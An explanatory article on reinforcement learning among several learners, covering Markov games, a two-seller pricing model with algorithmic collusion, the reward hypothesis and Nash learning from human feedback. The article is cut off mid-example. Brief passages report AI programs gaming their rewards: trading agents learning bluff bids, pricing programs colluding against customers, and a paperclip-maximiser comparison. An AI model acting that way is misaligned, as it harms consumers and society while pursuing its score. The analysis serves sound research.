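# Reinforcement learning without a fixed reward: agents that learn among other learners in games and markets

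## What reinforcement learning maximises, and what other learners change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the correct answers. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get a higher total score in future. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, choose which advertisement a web page shows, and refine language models.

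The basic theory assumes a single learner in a world whose rules don't change. Under that assumption, a best way of acting exists, and there are procedures that find it. But in a market, the price that earns a shop the most depends on what the shop across the street charges, and that shop may be running its own learning program.

### One learner in a fixed world

The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns states into actions is its policy. A policy can be a lookup table or a neural network, and it may pick actions at random with chosen probabilities. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

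$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, and the shorter route is worth more. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows that policy. Reinforcement learning maximises this expected return.

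The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. The reward function and the transition probabilities do not change over time, and the positive results that follow depend on this.

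If the states and actions are finite in number and $\gamma$ is below 1, an optimal policy exists: one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy, in every state at once. This is less obvious than it sounds, since one policy might have been better in some states and worse in others, with no overall winner. The proof goes through an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Write $V^*(s)$ for the best achievable value in state $s$. Then

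$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

In words, the value of a state is the highest available sum of immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Substituting any guess for $V^*$ into the right-hand side gives a new guess. Each substitution multiplies the largest error by $\gamma$ or less, so the guesses converge to a single solution from any starting point. A policy that picks the maximising action in each state attains that value without randomising. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states the existence result slightly more generally, for a discrete set of states and a finite set of actions.

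Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives a small example. A corridor has three cells: left, middle and right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the middle cell, stepping right has value $V = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V$ is about 0.976. The same calculation for the left cell gives about 0.857, and the optimal policy is to go right everywhere. To decide what to do in the left cell, the agent needs only the middle cell's value of 0.976 and does not have to work out again how to act there. According to Garrido-Merchán, this separation between states and the fact that randomising is never necessary are the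 two conveniences that disappear once other agents arrive.

The corridor calculation used the transition probabilities, which a learning agent seldom knows. Q-learning does without them. The agent keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose it takes $a$ in $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$. It then updates one entry:

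$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big].$$

The bracket is the gap between the target (the reward plus the agent's estimate of what comes next) and the current entry. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of that gap each update closes. If every entry for the corridor starts at zero and $\eta = 0.5$, the first successful step into the right-hand cell raises the entry for "middle, go right" to 0.5. The next time the agent moves from left to middle, it receives no reward, but the target is now $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so the entry for "left, go right" rises to 0.225. In this way, the reward affects entries further back one cell at a time. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one to keep discovering things.

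Murphy reports that the table converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Convergence also requires that the agent face the same Markov decision process throughout, a condition that is easy to overlook because it is built into the model.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, because no table could hold an entry for every possible screen image or order book. The deep Q-network of 2015 learned Atari video games from the picture on the screen. To keep training stable, it stored past transitions in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it, and it computed its targets from an older, temporarily frozen copy of the network. It needed these stabilisers because a network that learns from its own estimates, on data that another policy generated, can diverge.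 Other deep methods directly adjust the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises expected return, which remains the aim of all these methods.

### Several learners at once

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents. All of them observe the state and act at the same time. The next state and each agent's own reward depend on the combination of all their actions. Each agent also has its own value function, which depends on every agent's policy.

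How much trouble this causes depends on how the agents' rewards relate. If all agents receive the same reward, they form a team, and "optimal" keeps its usual meaning. If two agents have exactly opposed rewards, the game is zero-sum, as in chess or heads-up poker, and much of the single-agent theory still applies. Markets fall into the remaining class, general-sum games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

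An agent's problem reduces exactly to the single-agent case when the policies of all other agents are fixed. The others' behaviour is then part of the environment, and averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over their actions in each state gives an ordinary Markov decision process. An optimal policy in this process is a best response, meaning a policy that earns the agent the most against those particular opponents. The reduction also works when opponents remember past play, provided their memory is finite and the agent's state includes it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rely on this when they study pricing programs that choose among 15 prices based on both sellers' last prices. Fixing one program's policy leaves the other with a Markov decision process of $15 \times 15 = 225$ states, which is small enough to solve exactly.

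A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, but some games have them only with randomised policies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. A program that always picks its highest-scoring action cannot represent that solution. An equilibrium can also be bad for every agent, and a game can have more than one, whereas the optimal value in a Markov decision process is always unique.

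When the other agents also learn, their policies change, and so do the average outcomes of the agent's own actions. Its decision problem therefore keeps changing, a difficulty known as non-stationarity. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies, and agents that learn separately may never settle on stable policies.

### Two sellers

A pricing game with two sellers makes this concrete. Calvano and colleagues used it in 2020 for an influential experiment on learning programs, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso replicate it. Each seller makes its product at a cost of $c = 1$ and sets a price. Customers choose between product 1, product 2 and buying nothing, and the share that buys from seller $i$ is

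$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}.$$

Economists call this logit demand. Here $a = 2$ measures how attractive the products are, and $\mu = 0.25$ determines how strongly customers respond to price differences, with a smaller $\mu$ meaning a stronger response. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing, which has an attractiveness of 0. Profit per potential customer is $(p_i - c)\,q_i$.

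A seller that takes its rival's price as given raises its own until the extra margin no longer makes up for the customers it loses. With logit demand, this happens where $p_i - c = \mu/(1-q_i)$. Both sellers satisfy this condition when each charges 1.473, serves about 47% of customers and earns 0.223. These prices are the Nash equilibrium of the one-period game, and any higher price counts as supracompetitive.

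Two sellers that set their prices jointly would lose nothing when a customer moves from one to the other, so they would worry only about customers who leave the market. Their best common price is 1.925. At that price each earns 0.337, half as much again as when they compete, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) observes of the same model that the pair could keep raising prices for ever if customers could not choose to buy nothing. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports the same benchmark prices, 1.4729 for competing sellers and 1.9250 for joint pricing.

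If the rival keeps charging 1.925, a seller does best by undercutting it at about 1.662. The seller then takes 62% of the customers and earns 0.412, while the rival earns 0.201. Matching the rival's price is best when the rival charges 1.473. The table gives a seller's profit at these three prices.

| Own price | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.662 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.297 | 0.368 |
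| 1.662 | 0.195 | 0.293 | 0.412 |
| 1.925 | 0.118 | 0.201 | 0.337 |

The numbers in the table are fixed, and cost, demand and the profit formula are the same in every column, but the best row differs between columns. If the sellers take turns, each choosing its most profitable price given the other's last price, prices starting from 1.925 fall to 1.662, 1.555, 1.508, 1.488 and on towards 1.473. A seller whose program had correctly learned on Monday that 1.662 was the best price would find by Friday that it no longer was, because the other seller's price had changed.

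If sellers can choose only the top or bottom price, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A seller earns more at the bottom price whether its rival chooses the top price (0.368 against 0.337) or the bottom one (0.223 against 0.118), but each seller earns less when both choose the bottom price than when both choose the top.

When the game is repeated, a rival can react to earlier prices. It might charge 1.925 until someone charges anything else, then charge 1.473 forever, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. Undercutting this rival at 1.662 raises profit by 0.074 in the first period but lowers it by 0.115 in every later one, so for any discount factor above about 0.39 the best response is to stay at 1.925. Two grim triggers therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, with a price well above the one-period equilibrium price. Experiments are needed to find out whether learning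 programs arrive at strategies like these.

### Three meanings of "no fixed reward"

People who say that markets offer a learner no fixed reward may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse but call for different remedies.

In the mildest case, the payoff rule is fixed but the best action changes. The two sellers are an example. Each has a well-defined reward, its profit, and a best response to any fixed rival policy, but that best response changes as the rival's policy changes.

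A stronger claim is that although each agent maximises its own return, there is no single function that the group as a whole maximises. Murphy makes the related point that when a group is trained centrally in a general-sum game, it may be impossible to define one reward for everybody. Matching pennies is a small example of a game with no common function. If the players take turns switching to the side of the coin that is better for them, they are back where they began after four switches. A function that rose at every switch would have to be higher at the end than at the start, which is impossible because the players' choices are the same at both points.

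The two sellers are not an example of this, at least in the one-period game. The logarithm of a seller's profit is $\ln(p_i - c) + (a - p_i)/\mu - \ln D$, where $D$ is the denominator of the demand formula and is the same for both. The sum of the first two terms for both sellers, minus a single $\ln D$, is a function that rises whenever either seller, acting alone, raises its own profit. Such a function is called a potential. This one peaks where both prices are 1.473, which is why the alternating replies settled there. Neither seller is trying to maximise this function, and it differs from joint profit, which peaks where both prices are 1.925. So an agent's best action can change as others change theirs, even when such a common function exists. The argument does not extend to sellers who condition their prices on past prices, since they are playing a larger game.

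The third claim is that no reward expresses the goal, which can happen even with a single agent. Suppose the owner of two shops wants the same price in both and does not care which. A reward that depends only on the current shop and its current price cannot express this goal. If "both high" and "both low" are each optimal, then either price is optimal in each shop, so a high price in one and a low price in the other is also optimal. Giving the agent a memory of the other shop's price would fix this case. Researchers have long disputed whether every sensible goal can be expressed as a reward, and the answer depends on what one assumes about preferences.

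An opposing view holds that markets are the one place where the reward is not in doubt. In *Markets as the ultimate RL environment*, a post on a personal blog, JonLuca calls money a "perfectly objective reward function". Designers of a driving program must decide how much to penalise a near miss with the kerb relative to a sharp brake. On this view, a trading program needs no such weighting, because the account balance either rises or falls.

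This answers the third claim fairly well for a trading firm, but not completely. The post lists net present value, profit and loss, and the Sharpe ratio (average return in excess of a safe investment, divided by the variability of that excess return) as the reward. These can rank the same two policies differently, so somebody still has to choose among them. The Sharpe ratio is also not a sum of step-by-step rewards.

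The objectivity of money does not rebut the other two claims. The sellers in the table are paid in exact amounts of money, yet their best price still changes. JonLuca concedes this a few paragraphs later, writing that a program that finds an inefficiency and trades on it makes the inefficiency disappear, and that the environment is "fundamentally non-stationary and explicitly multi-agent".

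## The assumptions behind a single reward

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that a reward can express any goal, whether or not other agents are present. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

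### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the record of everything the agent observed and did. Since one policy can lead to different histories by chance, the preferences must also cover gambles over histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest observation and action, fits the preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory, published in the 1940s.

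A single reward assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a shop owner cannot decide between a plan that earns more and a plan that keeps on a long-serving employee. If she were indifferent, adding one pound of profit to either plan would make her prefer it. If she still cannot decide after the pound is added, she is not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete. A single reward cannot represent such preferences because it assigns each plan a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

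Preferences must also be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. A buyer might break this rule by choosing the better of two machines if their prices are within £100 of each other, and the cheaper one otherwise. Offered machines at £1,000, £1,080 and £1,160, each better than the last, he prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can contain such a cycle. This is reasonable for a single buyer, because a dealer could keep swapping the machines in a circle and charge him a small fee each time. It is less clearly reasonable for a group, because majority votes can form a cycle even when every member's preferences are transitive.

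Under the independence assumption, if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C must be better than a coin toss between B and C. Suppose a delivery firm wants the highest average profit with at most one late parcel a day on average. Plan A earns 4 a day with no late parcels, plan B earns 10 with two, and plan C earns nothing with none. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if it tosses a coin each morning between A and C, it earns 2 on average. If it tosses between B and C, it earns 5 on average with an average of one late parcel, which the limit allows, so it prefers the gamble that contains B. This violates independence.

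Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The delivery firm violates this too. Its best plan might earn 10 with one late parcel, its second-best might earn 4 with none, and its worst might have three late parcels. Mixing the best plan with any chance of the worst, however small, raises the average above one late parcel, so the mixture ranks below the second-best plan. With no chance of the worst plan, the mixture is just the best plan, which ranks above the second-best. No mixture is therefore exactly as good as the second-best plan.

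Engineers often replace a limit like the firm's with a penalty, which nearly works. Of the original plans, the firm's best choice is to toss a coin between A and B, for an average profit of 7 and an average of one late parcel. With a penalty of 3 per late parcel, A scores 4, B scores 10 − 6 = 4, and every mixture of the two scores 4. The coin toss is therefore optimal, but so is choosing B every day and delivering two parcels late.

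The fifth condition is Bowling and colleagues' own and concerns time. Write $u$ for the utility of a history, and $t \cdot A$ for a step $t$ followed by the history $A$. The condition amounts to

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

The condition is that adding the same step to the start of two histories can shrink the gap in preference between them but cannot reverse it. The factor $\gamma(t)$ acts as the discount factor and can vary from step to step. A diner who likes variety violates this condition. He prefers pasta on Tuesday if he had curry on Monday, and curry if he had pasta, so the gap between Tuesday's curry and Tuesday's pasta would have to be both positive and negative.

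The first four conditions alone are enough to define a reward, which at each step equals the change in the utility of the agent's whole history. This works for the diner, but the reward depends on everything that has happened, so computing it can require a complete memory of the past. The condition on time makes a Markov reward possible.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues started from behaviour instead of preferences in an earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In one version of their problem, a designer names the policies she would accept in a given environment. They ask whether some Markov reward gives all of those policies the same value and every other policy a lower one.

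In a shorter account with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe the task of walking all the way round a grid with an obstacle in the middle, in either direction. This task raises the same difficulty as the owner's wish for equal prices in two shops. If a reward makes both "always clockwise" and "always counterclockwise" optimal, a step in either direction is optimal in every cell of the loop. An agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever therefore earns as much reward as one that completes its laps.

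Some tasks can be expressed with a single reward only if the requirement is weakened. Suppose the owner accepts any prices except high prices in both shops. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies tie for first place makes the unacceptable one tie with them. If the acceptable policies only need to rank above the unacceptable one, a reward of 1 for each low price is enough, because the acceptable policies score 2, 1 and 1, and the other scores 0.

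Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of some small environments, most with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting had some sets that no reward could express, and such sets became more common as the policies within a set became less alike. They checked each set efficiently with a linear program. In a known environment, a policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state. The program can therefore either find rewards that rank the acceptable policies above all others or show that none exist. The result applies only to that environment. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

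Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, apply a stricter test, which requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, including poor ones. They argue that training in a complicated environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must correctly rank the policies that training does find.

Suppose a city has one bus and judges each plan by whichever of two districts is served worse. Sending the bus north every day scores 2 for the north and 0 for the south, and sending it south does the reverse. Tossing a coin each morning gives both districts 1 on average, so the city ranks the coin toss above either fixed plan. No single reward can produce this ranking, because the value of the toss is the average of the values of the two fixed plans, and an average cannot exceed both. Skalse and Abate prove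 more generally that one reward reproduces a ranking based on several objectives only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

Attitudes to risk are hard to express with a single reward for another reason. Suppose a gambler's satisfaction is the square root of her total winnings, without discounting. A payment of 4 adds 2 to her satisfaction if it is her first, but only about 0.54 if she already has 12. A Markov reward must assign the payment the same number in both cases. Skalse and Abate show that, apart from trivial cases, no Markov reward has a return that is a curved function of another reward's return. Their result assumes that the discount factor is at least 0.5 and that the match must hold for every conceivable sequence of states and actions.

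Their last class of tasks concerns what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known maze, a designer can list the cells with no way back to the start and penalise entering them, but no single reward does this in every maze.

One result in the same paper supports using rewards. If the goal is a single policy that never randomises and depends only on the current state, there is always a reward that makes it the only optimal policy. One such reward is 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. This result is of limited use because the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state.

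Adding memory to the state fixes some of these failures. For the walker, the diner and the gambler, an ordinary reward works if the state includes the last direction, the last meal or the winnings so far, though the larger state makes learning harder. Memory does not help the delivery firm or the city, because they care about averages over outcomes in a way that expected reward cannot capture. Expected reward always values a gamble at the average value of its parts. The Sharpe ratio, which some trading firms use as a goal, has the same problem because it depends on variability, which is a property of the whole spread of outcomes.

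Using several rewards at once removes some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that, except in degenerate cases, a list of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the two-shop example, one reward could be 1 for a high price in the first shop and −1 for a high price in the second, and the other reward could be the reverse. Equal prices make both totals 0, while unequal prices make one total 1 and the other −1. If neither total may fall below −0.5, only equal prices pass. But an owner who sets each shop's price by a separate coin toss also averages 0 on both rewards, so this test works only for policies that do not randomise.

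### Is reward enough?

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and its abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. This claim is about what an agent must become good at to pursue almost any goal, whereas the reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express every goal. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. On this view, researchers do not need a separate objective for perception, memory or social skill.

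Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward that was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had given programs separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames, and AlphaZero learned all of these from the one signal. But Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. Extending the result to the natural world is a conjecture, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

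Proponents of a single reward treat other agents as part of the environment. If those agents adapt, they say, the environment depends on its history, like a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt. They add that reward maximisation, unlike equilibrium play, has a unique optimal value. This argument holds for one agent if every other agent's learning rule is fixed. It does not settle what two designers should build when each one's program is the other's environment, because neither environment is defined until both have chosen their programs.

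Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that most real tasks have several conflicting objectives, and that combining them in a weighted sum rules out some solutions. Suppose a kitchen robot has three possible plans. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, the second scores 0 for cleanliness and 10 for quiet, and the third scores 4 for both. If cleanliness has weight $w$ and quiet $1-w$, the plans' weighted scores are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced plan.

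If only averages matter, the household can toss a coin between the extreme plans and get 5 and 5 on average, which beats the balanced plan's 4 and 4. If it wants a tolerable balance every day, the designer can set the robot's reward each evening to the lower of its two scores. The balanced plan then gets 4 and the extremes get 0. Vamplew and colleagues are right about weighted sums, but a scalar reward can take other forms, such as this minimum.

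The example of strict priorities is harder to answer. Suppose a robot must never trade any safety for cleanliness, and cleanliness runs from 0 to 1,000. A penalty of 1,001 per injury outweighs any possible gain in cleanliness when the injury is certain. But a robot that maximises its average score will accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of an injury, which lowers that average by about 1, in exchange for two points of cleanliness. A larger penalty only lowers the risk the robot will accept for the same gain. Strict priorities therefore violate the continuity condition. A defender of the single reward can reply that nobody really has such priorities, since people risk injury to drive to the shops, but some designers and regulators do want hard limits.

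Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can tolerate hunger for hours or days, and food is worth more to it when it is hungry. They conclude that animals don't trade off their drives at a fixed rate. But a single reward that depends on how hungry the animal is could reproduce this, so the evidence is stronger against giving each drive a fixed weight than against combining the drives into a single number.

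Vamplew and colleagues' engineering argument is stronger. An agent that tracks its objectives separately can learn in advance what to do under other priorities, so it can switch quickly when its owners change their minds. It can also report which trade-off lay behind a decision. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gains ever more abilities by collecting round pebbles for reward. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips consumes all available resources. In their market example, programs that trade home-generated electricity might learn to submit bluff bids because these raise the reward, even though society would not accept them.

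Silver and colleagues' defenders can still say that most of these objections don't address their hypothesis, which is about where abilities come from, not which reward is safe or convenient. Vamplew and colleagues themselves accept the hypothesis for knowledge, learning and imitation. Silver and colleagues also let the environment, which issues the reward, depend on the whole history, so theorems about Markov rewards don't apply directly to their hypothesis, though the cases about averages do. They write that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and attitudes to risk. With memory, it can represent many such attitudes, but not the delivery firm's limit.

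### Checkable answers and compared answers

A reward is easiest to choose when somebody can check the result. To train a language model on mathematics, a company collects problems with known solutions, lets the model write out its reasoning, and gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches and 0 if it does not. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. None of the five conditions is a problem here, because a policy's value is the share of problems it gets right. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised one model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Even this reward is a stand-in for what the designers want, because checking the final answer does not catch bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

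There is no answer key for the better of two summaries or the more helpful reply. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program fits a score to each answer that predicts the comparisons, and the language model trains to produce high-scoring answers. The standard formula for the prediction, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the share of judges who prefer A to B depend only on the gap between their scores:

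$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Suppose three judges rank three answers, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Under the formula, a two-thirds majority requires a score gap of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which would put A 2.08 above itself, so no scores fit. Even without the formula, no scores could rank the majority's choice higher in all three pairs.

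If the judges compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting model gives A, B and C the same score. It then predicts that A wins half its comparisons. A does win half overall, two thirds against B and one third against C, so changing A's score would not improve the fit.

This tie depends on how the company collected the data. If the judges' opinions stay the same but the company collects twice as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair, the best fit puts A 0.27 above B and 0.13 above C. A language model that maximises this score will always answer A, even though two thirds of the judges prefer C to A.

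Suppose instead that the model answers at random, choosing A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against this mixture, A wins with probability $\tfrac12 + (b-c)/6$, B with $\tfrac12 + (c-a)/6$, and C with $\tfrac12 + (a-b)/6$. The three differences from one half add up to zero, so unless all are zero, some answer beats the mixture. They are all zero only when $a = b = c$, so the equal mixture is the only policy that no answer beats on average. Every policy is optimal under the tied scores, so they do not single out this one.

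A defender of scores can reasonably reply that majority votes ignore how strongly people feel. If each judge gives 3 points to a first choice, 2 to a second and 1 to a third, every answer gets 6. The tie accurately reflects the judges' satisfaction, so mixing the answers gains nothing. The case for mixing is strongest where winning comparisons is itself the aim, for example when users choose between rival assistants.

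### Learning from preferences as a game

In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a remedy that they called Nash learning from human feedback. They replace the score for each answer with a preference model, which takes a question and two answers and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Since it evaluates pairs, it can represent a cycle. Training then becomes a two-player game in which each player is a policy for answering questions and wins if the judges prefer its answer. The objective is

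$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats an answer from $\pi'$, averaged over questions. The game is zero-sum and both sides have the same options, so a solution wins at least half the time on average against every opponent. In the example of the three judges, the solution is the equal mixture.

In practice, developers also want the trained model to stay close to a reference policy $\mu$, usually the model before this stage of training, so that it keeps writing sensible text. Munos and colleagues therefore charge each player $\tau$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\mu$, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two operations. It first moves the current policy $\pi_t$ part of the way towards the reference, and then raises the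 probability of answers that do well against this blend:

$$\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. In an example with the three judges, $\eta = 1$, $\tau = 0.25$, the reference gives all answers equal probability, and the policy starts at 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. The blend is 53% A and 23% each for B and C. Against this blend, C wins 55% of the time, A 50% and B 45%, so the new policy is 53% A, 22% B and 25% C. The next round gives 48%, 24% and 28%, and the probabilities eventually settle at one third each.

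In this example, without blending, a rise in A makes C more successful, the rise in C helps B, and the probabilities circle the equal mixture and drift away from it. Munos and colleagues prove that, with blending and suitably shrinking steps, the policy's divergence from the solution of the penalised game falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so their practical version samples answers and adjusts the network's parameters. They tested it on summarising online posts, with a larger language model as judge. Versions that blended in a modest amount of the reference did best in head-to-head comparisons, ahead of standard training on scores and plain self-play, in which the model trains against its current self.

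In 2025, Tiapkin and colleagues published a method that reduces the distance to the solution by a constant factor per round, which is much faster than $1/T$ once a policy is close. At a conference the same year, Zhang and colleagues presented a version that does not need to estimate win rates for individual answers. They tested it on general chat with AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as judge. After a correction for answer length, a model they built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 won about 42% of comparisons with a much larger GPT-4 model. Their model also did better than a comparable method that fits scores.

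It is less clear how often cycles occur among real judges. Kaizhao Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that if judges' rankings are sufficiently random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Real judges agree far more than this result assumes, at least about plainly bad answers. Benchmark results do not settle the question either. AlpacaEval compares every model with the same fixed opponent, while the game's solution is meant to hold up against any opponent, including one trained to beat it.

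## What happens when several agents learn at once

Two learning programs can keep adjusting to each other without ever settling, as the answering policies did before Munos and colleagues blended in a reference policy. The problem starts with the update each agent makes after every step. It finds the right values when the other agents keep their policies fixed, but if they change their policies, it can miss those values however much data it gets.

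### Frozen opponents and learning opponents

In the corridor of three cells, a step succeeded with probability 0.8. Suppose the failures happen because a second robot is standing in the way. If that robot's policy doesn't change, the first robot can treat it as part of the corridor. The 0.8 is an average over the second robot's behaviour, but it remains constant. Going right is still worth 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the left one, and Q-learning finds these values as before.

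Now suppose the second robot earns a reward for every attempt it blocks, and learns to block half of them. The value of the middle cell then satisfies $V = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times V$, so it drops to 0.909, and the value of the left cell drops to 0.744. The first robot's table still holds the old numbers. The left cell's target includes the middle cell's entry, so the left cell's entry cannot settle on the right value until the middle cell's does. By then the second robot may have changed again. Each update still closes part of the gap to the target, but the target moves. Q-learning's convergence guarantee also requires a shrinking learning rate, which makes an agent follow a changing opponent more and more slowly.

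Deep reinforcement learning adds a second problem, because the replay buffer holds experience with opponents who have since changed their behavior. Suppose half of the records stored by one of the two sellers date from when its rival charged 1.925, and half from after the rival cut its price to 1.473. The seller's average profit in the buffer is 0.295 at a price of 1.473, 0.304 at 1.662 and 0.228 at 1.925. If the seller uses a network that predicts profit from its own price alone, it will therefore choose 1.662. But at the rival's current price, charging 1.662 earns 0.195, while charging 1.473 earns 0.223. The buffer's averages would be correct for a rival that chose between the two prices at random with equal probability, but the seller never faced such a rival.

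A common partial remedy is to give the network that estimates values every agent's action during training, so that it no longer averages together the records from the two periods. But as Garrido-Merchán points out, this solves only the averaging problem. The value of what comes next still depends on the policies all the agents will follow from then on, and those policies are still changing.

### Matching pennies, round by round

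Matching pennies is small enough to follow two learners by hand. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and player 2 gets the opposite. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1's expected reward is $4(p-\tfrac12)(q-\tfrac12)$, so it gains by raising $p$ whenever $q$ is above one half, while player 2 gains by lowering $q$ whenever $p$ is above one half. Let both take a small step in the profitable direction at the same time:

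$$p \leftarrow p + 0.1\,(q - \tfrac12), \qquad q \leftarrow q - 0.1\,(p - \tfrac12).$$

The players start at $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$. After one round, player 2 has lowered $q$ to 0.49 to exploit player 1's excess of heads. After two rounds, $q$ is 0.48 and player 1 has begun to lower $p$, which is now 0.599. After three rounds, $p$ is 0.597 and $q$ is 0.470. The table shows selected later rounds.

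| Rounds played | $p$ (player 1) | $q$ (player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.497 | 0.392 |
| 32 | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| 47 | 0.496 | 0.626 |
| 63 | 0.637 | 0.501 |
| 126 | 0.687 | 0.502 |
| 200 | 0.627 | 0.261 |

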